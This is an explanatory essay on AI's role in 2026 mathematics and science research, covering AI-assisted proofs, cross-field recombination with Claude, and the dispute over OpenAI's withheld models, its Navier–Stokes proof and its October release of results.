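Gowers at first misheard the news about unit distances and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer trying many constructions and getting lucky. Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem in December, also with a counterexample. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that an internal model built a transformation that doesn't.

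But the Aaronson-Ambainis result is a proof, and in November AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Skill at finding counterexamples is therefore no longer enough to explain AI's successes.

### One toolkit in eighteen fields

Matthew Schwartz's work with Claude is a more deliberate test of recombination. Schwartz (2026) says in *BootLoops* that none of the toolkit's methods has a new ingredient. He wants to fill in the "convex hull" of existing science, meaning the region between things people already know. This is close to how Gans modelled AI, as a tool that answers questions between known points but not beyond them.

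One link runs from particle physics to biology. Physicists need thousands of difficult integrals to predict how particles scatter, and they have developed ways to reduce these to a few. Biologists comparing possible evolutionary trees need the same kind of integral, because they average the probability of their data over every value of the unknown quantities.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads three times and then tails. A fair coin would do this with probability 1/16. If the chance of heads, p, could be anything from 0 to 1, averaging p³(1 − p) over all those values gives exactly 1/20, so the data slightly favour the fair coin. For a real tree, biologists usually estimate the average by random sampling, but BootLoops can calculate it as an exact fraction in many cases. Claude chooses and writes the programs, which do all the arithmetic.

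Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, recounts how Schwartz applied AI tools to ecology. In 2005, Rampal Etienne had published an equation for testing whether chance alone could explain the changing mix of trees in a forest. The equation ignores all differences between species and treats births, deaths and migration as random. It was too hard to calculate on a large scale, but Schwartz and Claude managed it for an island in Panama and found that the mix of species there changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

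James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the calculation but expected it to "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", because they already knew, less precisely, that a lottery was too slow. He suggested using the same calculation to study something ecologists did want to know, the effects of competition and of differences between species. Subtracting the lottery's prediction from the data and studying what was left could reveal these effects.

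Something similar happened in almost every project outside physics. Claude also favoured old, highly cited debates. If thousands of scientists relied on its judgement, they might all apply their methods to the same few debates.

Schwartz counts 36 manuscripts in 18 fields after three months, or about one every two and a half days. He is still verifying them, the paper on BootLoops reports mostly physics results, and Anthropic funded the work. The project is good evidence that AI makes links between distant fields easy to find, but it can't yet show how many of those links matter. Specialists in those fields can check for themselves, because anyone can use the toolkit with any language model.

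### The price of a calculation

AI can now do research calculations in theoretical physics cheaply. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

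If an expert's day costs $500, the AI did the same work for less than 1% of the price. In Weitzman's growth model, where the cost of testing limits growth, this kind of change matters most. But each problem was well defined, so someone had already decided what was worth calculating. Long projects also need higher reliability than single answers. If the AI gets 49 out of 50 calculations right, a chain of ten would be entirely correct only about 82% of the time.

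von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, describes a much larger calculation. A former theoretical physicist, he had challenged AI companies to solve a problem in his old subfield that he expected to be out of reach because of the computing involved, not because nobody knew how to do it in principle. Claude solved it within a month. He had chosen a calculation on purpose, since nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. The result is a feat of extensive computation, and it shows little about recombination.

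The price of the computing also leaves out the expert's time. In *Vibe Physics*, Schwartz describes writing a physics paper with Claude in two weeks instead of the usual year. The paper took more than 110 drafts, and Claude was careless enough that Schwartz found his expertise essential for checking the work.

### Solving problems and choosing them

In May, Daniel Litt called the unit distance result the first thing an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself. Six months later, AI had helped settle the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians and computer scientists are clearly solving stated problems much faster than before.

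It is less clear how long the rise can last without new questions. People posed all the problems described here. Litt notes that the best autonomous work so far has come from running AI systems on whole lists of problems, some of which they solve. Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems that AI can solve, and its researchers pose 100 new ones a year. If AI solves 500 a year, it clears the list in two and a half years, after which the field can solve only 100 a year unless someone poses good questions faster. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions and building theories too, which would remove this limit.

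Some results improve understanding more than others. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" when asked whether the unit distance proof teaches us something about geometry. The proof shows that number theory is more useful to geometry than people suspected, but it brings no powerful new geometric tools. In the Jacobian case, mathematicians have the answer but are still trying to understand why those coefficients work.

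The practical effects are even smaller. The new method for spanning trees improves on one that was already within a small constant factor of the ideal, and a set of points whose number has 10^36 digits has no practical use. None of these results shortens clinical trials, though they could matter later if their techniques spread.

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, takes the optimistic side in *A golden age of science is coming* (October 2026). The recombination argument allows for such a golden age even if AI never produces a wholly new idea, because many existing methods have never reached the fields that could use them. If 200 fields each had ten useful methods, trying every method in every other field would mean about 400,000 pairings. If finding the right question for each pairing took a specialist two weeks, one specialist would need 16,000 years, a thousand would need 16 years, and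 100,000 would need about two months.

That calculation assumes a steady supply of specialists who can tell an interesting result from a merely correct one. Many learned to do this as students, through the kind of work that Schwartz now gives to Claude, and he writes that he still doesn't know how to train graduate students. Claude reproduced the results of one of his papers in about twenty minutes, using a better algorithm than the one in the code he had spent weeks writing.

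## When the strongest systems are private: the dispute of 2026

Anyone can use BootLoops, but people outside OpenAI couldn't run the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. In September and October 2026 the company used a newer model to solve hundreds of open problems, including one that carries a $1 million prize. It made the solutions free to read but withheld the model, and many mathematicians objected. The loss to science depends mainly on how many good questions outsiders have that the company would never ask, and on whether people who expect to be beaten to a result stop sharing their ideas.

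### How far ahead the private systems were

Around the start of August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the text the model generated to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of Sol, a model the company already sold. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September, so outsiders waited about five weeks for it.

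For some of the results, even that short wait may not have mattered. *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that, according to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, his company's Claude Fable, which was already on sale, reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours. But a problem is easier to solve once people know it has a solution, so Fable might not have found these results first.

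OpenAI's next model had a clearer lead. The company described it in September as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and still hadn't released it four weeks later. Companies sometimes let chosen outsiders use a withheld model, as Anthropic did with the start-up that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the best models on sale. If a company uses a model privately for two months before selling it, and open-weight developers need another six months to match it, a laboratory that relies on free downloads is eight months behind the company's staff. That delay puts a mathematician at a disadvantage in a race to solve a famous problem against rivals with newer models, but it need not matter to an ecologist with a question that nobody else is asking, as long as the older model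 is good enough to answer it.

Some of this work also takes more computing power than a university can afford. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) estimates very roughly that a typical result from OpenAI's October release cost $100 to $1,000. Anthropic used up to $10,000 of computing per target in its protein-design work, then released its optimised code for free. The September proof used far more computing. Willison calculates that the text OpenAI's agents generated that week, on all the problems they tried, would have cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices. The successful proof accounted for about $6.5 million of that.

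| Work | Approximate computing cost | What $100,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August results | $200 each | 500 results |
| OpenAI's October results | $100 to $1,000 each | 100 to 1,000 results |
| Anthropic's protein designs | Up to $10,000 per target | At least 10 targets |
| OpenAI's September proof | $6.5 million | 1.5% of the search |

The first two rows of the table leave out failed attempts. In October OpenAI published results on 372 problems after trying about 4,000. If a failure cost as much as a success, each result cost about 11 times the amount listed, or $1,100 to $11,000. Many university departments could still have afforded that, but they couldn't have bought access to the model.

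### Euler on Monday, Navier–Stokes on Tuesday

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and blood move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for the answer. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion.

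On 7 September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a proof that an Euler flow can break down in this way when a smooth outside force acts on it. They built on a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with a great deal of help from both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Their collaboration was personal, not an Anthropic project. The next day, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that a Navier–Stokes flow can also break down under a smooth force.

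*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's own account. The company had been training the new model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, so it set agents to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Nearly 100 agents settled the Euler question for the case with no outside force in about 50 hours. This encouraged OpenAI to move agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

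If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done as much work as one agent running continuously for 100 years. OpenAI also encouraged different groups to try different approaches, then shared each group's most useful findings with the others. A single company can therefore produce some variety and recombine the results. But all these groups were working on a problem that OpenAI had chosen, partly because of a rumour.

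OpenAI says that its staff and agents saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. It recognises that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first, and it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

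None of this shows that OpenAI copied anything. The similarity looked suspicious because few people besides Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to approach the Navier–Stokes problem through a smooth force. But the official prize problem includes a version with a smooth force, and OpenAI says it assigned separate groups of agents to versions with and without a breakdown.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether other researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work. They have to trust the companies' assurances that it is safe, much as makers of diagnostic tests had to trust Celera. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern warned of a race to control research data, and a company that hosts scientists' conversations could collect more of that data than anyone else.

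Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, complains that AI companies have a conflict of interest because they compete with their own customers, using models those customers can't get. He is more hopeful about cost, and compares OpenAI's system to Deep Blue, the purpose-built IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The public couldn't use Deep Blue, but a phone now plays far better chess. If the price of a given amount of AI work fell tenfold each year, a $6.5 million search would cost $65,000 after two years.

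### What a rumour is worth

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao argued that promising problems had become the scarce resource in mathematics. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort, which may solve it before the original project has time to develop. He feared that mathematicians would respond by keeping their best problems to themselves.

A rumour can be valuable even if it contains no mathematics. Suppose a serious attempt on a famous problem costs $5 million and has a 2% chance of success. A company that picks problems at random will spend $250 million on average for each one it solves. If a rumour narrows the choice to two problems, one of which the company's model can solve, the company will spend at most $10 million.

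Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, suggests that mathematicians used to share freely partly because proofs took so much effort. Someone who heard a full outline still had months of work to do, so sharing it carried little risk. That protection disappears when proofs take little effort. Colleagues have told Auffinger that they will no longer post papers on arXiv. Trainees have instead rushed papers online, afraid that others will quickly carry out strategies the trainees have already described. Buckmaster and Alpöge also published early, though they would have preferred to spend weeks making their machine-written proofs readable first.

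Opportunities to recombine ideas fall quickly when researchers stop sharing them. If five out of ten researchers keep their ideas to themselves, the number of pairs who can compare notes falls from 45 to 10. So far, the only evidence that researchers are hiding their work is a few anecdotes. October's record number of arXiv submissions doesn't show whether they are, because it covers many fields and could mask a loss of good ideas in mathematics.

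Younger researchers have the most to lose. Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, describes how Julia Stadlmann worked for two years to produce the first improvement in over a decade to a record on gaps between prime numbers. AI-assisted teams beat her result within days. The new record is a stronger result, but a student who expects to be overtaken like this may choose a different career.

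Juhász objects in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians were taking one another's ideas long before AI, sometimes without realising it. He already hesitates to discuss his own projects. He is right that the community was not perfectly open before AI. But a company with 10,000 agents could pursue every rumour it hears, while a rival professor can pursue only a few borrowed ideas a year.

### The advisory group and the October release

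In September OpenAI also announced that its model had solved many more problems, but gave no details, so anyone working on a well-known problem had to wonder whether the model had already solved it. The company approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. Another member, Hairer (2026), stresses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from confidentiality requirements.

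More than 600 people answered the group's request for opinions, though those with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. A clear plurality supported the recommendations the group published on 29 September. OpenAI released its results a week later and said it had drawn on the advice, but it followed some parts much more closely than others, as a comparison of *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* with OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and reports on the release shows.

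| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Published results from a private model and defended further testing |
| Put papers in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub while it explored community-run alternatives |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
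| State the time and cost for every result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number it had tried, about 4,000 |
| Translate proofs into a form a computer can check, as far as possible | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
| Pay for the work of understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

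The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, so this search took far fewer resources than the one in September. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

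The best-known result ruled out exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis in a quarter of the region where mathematicians hadn't been able to exclude them. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says a person who proved this result would have won "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. A month later, AI helped prove the full hypothesis.

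The model produced a result on only about 9% of the problems, but someone who saw only the list of 372 solutions might think it solves most of what people give it. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, according to Leech and colleagues. A student choosing a thesis topic would learn even more from a list of the failures than from their number. Tao has complained that companies' reluctance to disclose negative results makes it harder to see which problems are still beyond AI.

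Some mathematicians rejected the release entirely. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". The association denies that the release advances mathematics and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. By contrast, the advisory group believes companies would help more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models, according to Capucci (2026).

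The release very likely advanced mathematics. Within days, researchers outside OpenAI had posted a paper that followed up the Riemann result, so the published proof was useful even to people who couldn't run the model. The association's claim about understanding is better supported. Tao read about ten of the papers and found a few inventive ideas, but said that much of the collection was hard to understand. He also said that junior researchers working on overlapping problems had received no warning (EconoTimes, *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*, 2026).

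### The case for the companies

A published proof adds to public knowledge, whoever found it. Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who refuse a quick cure because they value the long search for one. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he argues, people who want to keep AI away from them should explain what the public gains from doing so. This is a good answer to people who want certain problems kept from AI, but it doesn't answer the advisory group's complaint, because if more people could use the strongest models, they would probably produce even more public knowledge.

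OpenAI also had practical reasons for delay. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was still in training, so the company had no finished version to sell. OpenAI says it tests unreleased models on mathematics and science to help it develop better tools for those fields and to tell people what to expect from the models. But it could learn much of this without competing with anyone by testing them on problems that experts have solved but not yet published, such as the physics calculations in TheoPhysEval.

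Safety can justify a longer delay, or permanent limits on some uses. A model that designs useful proteins might also help design a harmful one, and nobody can recall the model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. This is a stronger argument against open weights than against selling access, because a company can refuse dangerous requests to a model it hosts. Safety is a weak reason to keep a model from mathematicians, although a company can't easily separate a general model's mathematical ability from its other abilities.

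Training a frontier model is also very expensive, and a developer that gave away every model immediately would lose much of the revenue that pays for the next one. But unlike Celera, an AI company can publish its discoveries and still have a product to sell.

Free access is also growing, although demand has exceeded supply. By 10 August OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for its academic programme, representing up to 65,000 researchers. It chose the first 10,000 researchers by lottery, as few as 15% of those who wanted a place. In November it set a goal of 200,000.

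### One strong searcher and many weaker ones

A small example shows when outsiders need the tool itself and when its results are enough. Suppose a science has ten areas, each with ten useful combinations of ideas still to find. A company's strong model can find nine of the ten in any area where someone asks it good questions, but the company's staff know enough to do this in only two areas. Outside researchers work in all ten areas and, with their weaker tools, find three combinations in each. In the company's two areas, its nine include those three.

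The company finds 18 combinations, while the outsiders, whose systems are weaker, find 30 in total because they search more areas. The table shows how many combinations become public under four arrangements. The counts are based on three assumptions: researchers in four of the other eight areas can afford to buy access, those in six have enough computing power to run an open-weight model, and the company publishes its own results in every arrangement but the first.

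| Arrangement | Public results in the company's two areas | Public results in the other eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tool, private results | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Private tool, published results | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| Paid access | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| Open weights | 18 | 60 | 78 |

In the first case, other researchers are no better off than if the model didn't exist, though the public may still benefit from products such as new drugs. Isomorphic's proprietary drug-design system is close to this case. OpenAI's mathematics in September and October was an example of the second case. Publishing adds 12 results, but it almost doubles the number of pairs that researchers could try next, from 435 to 861.

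The order of the four cases can change. If the company worked in all ten areas and published everything, the public would get 90 results without anyone else using the model, more than in the table's open-weights case. The October release came fairly close to this, because the company could take thousands of problems that mathematicians had already written down and try them all.

But many useful questions aren't written down. Suppose half of the combinations in each area depend on a hunch or observation that only outsiders have. The company would find 45 of the other 50, and outsiders with weak tools would find 15 of theirs, for a total of 60. Selling the model to researchers in half of the areas would add another 15. Private research therefore comes closest to replacing broad access in fields with long lists of clearly stated problems, such as mathematics.

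Fear of losing races can also cancel the benefit of publication. If it led outsiders to keep half of their results to themselves, the total in the second row would fall from 42 to 30, the same as when the company published nothing and nobody was afraid. This is why Tao's warning matters even if all of OpenAI's proofs are correct and free to read.

Open weights have the highest total in the table partly because the example assumes that the open model is as good as the private one. If it were an older model that found only six in ten combinations, the total would be 60, less than with paid access. The total could also be lower if researchers all followed the model's advice about what to study. If those who downloaded it tried only the four combinations it ranked highest in each area, the total would be at most 48.

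The effect on future models could matter more than any of this. Suppose a company required to open its weights might not build the strong model at all, leaving the public with only 30 results. Open weights would then beat paid access, on average, only if the company were more than 75% likely to build the model anyway. Nobody knows the real likelihood. Several developers release open-weight models, so openness doesn't stop all investment, but the best models of 2026 came from companies that sell access.

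### Disclosure, free accounts and public computers

Disclosure is the easiest remedy because OpenAI already has records of the prompts, costs and failures. Publishing them would help people choose problems and judge what AI can do. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) adds two principles that address the Euler dispute more directly, which are to protect unpublished research by default and not to exploit privileged access to other people's research information. A promise to follow these principles would reassure researchers more if an outside auditor could check it.

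Advance notice is more difficult. Junior researchers would like to know that a company has solved their problem before they read about it in the news. But rival companies would learn where to look from a public list of problems that a model has solved, so an early warning could start the race it is meant to prevent.

Auffinger points to biology for evidence that a scientific community can change its own incentives. The Bermuda Principles called for the rapid release of human gene sequences. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement, which gave responsibilities to funders, producers and users of data, tried to ensure that the producers got proper credit. A mathematical version might give credit for posing a good problem or outlining an approach, so that sharing an idea early would help a mathematician's career even if a machine finished the proof. Universities could do this without the AI companies'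 cooperation. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October also called for new incentives, along with shared resources and long-term partnerships with industry.

Free accounts give outsiders a tool as well as information. The November programme provides ChatGPT Plus, and OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train its models on data participants share. Plus costs less than Pro, the plan by which OpenAI measured its October results, and neither includes a withheld model. The accounts therefore give good tools to researchers who had weak ones, which may be enough for the ecologist but not for someone competing with OpenAI.

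OpenAI has separately pledged $5 million for mathematicians who review AI-generated research. Spread over the 372 problems in the October release, that is about $13,400 each. If a postdoctoral researcher costs a university $100,000 a year, this would pay for about seven weeks of work on each problem. Seven weeks could be plenty for reviewing a short counterexample, but the paper on the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long.

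Koukoulopoulos wants governments to build a publicly funded alternative, an AI system modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries pay for jointly. Every researcher would get free basic access, and those with larger projects would apply for more computing power, as astronomers apply for time on a telescope. It could also protect confidential data and unpublished ideas, since its owner would have no reason to compete with its users. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, similarly wants models and their training data to be open, and opposes the concentration of computing power in private hands.

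Some funding for computing already exists. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to computing for AI, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers. The European Union has offered up to €10 billion of public funding for as many as seven very large computing centres and expects at least €20 billion more. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers can apply to it for computing time contributed by government agencies and companies.

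At 2026 prices, C$1 billion (roughly US$700 million) would pay for only about 100 searches as large as the one for Navier–Stokes, or for at least 700,000 attempts like those in the October release. Public money therefore goes much further if it funds modest searches by many people on their own questions than if it funds copies of the companies' largest projects.

Besides computers, researchers need a model to run on them. A particle collider can stay the best in the world for decades, but an AI model falls behind within months, so a public laboratory that trained its own would have to keep paying for new ones. It would be cheaper to run the best open-weight models and buy access to private ones where the terms protect unpublished work. Researchers who relied on the open models would still lose most races to solve famous problems, but they could study questions that no company had thought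 to ask and keep their ideas private until they were ready to publish.
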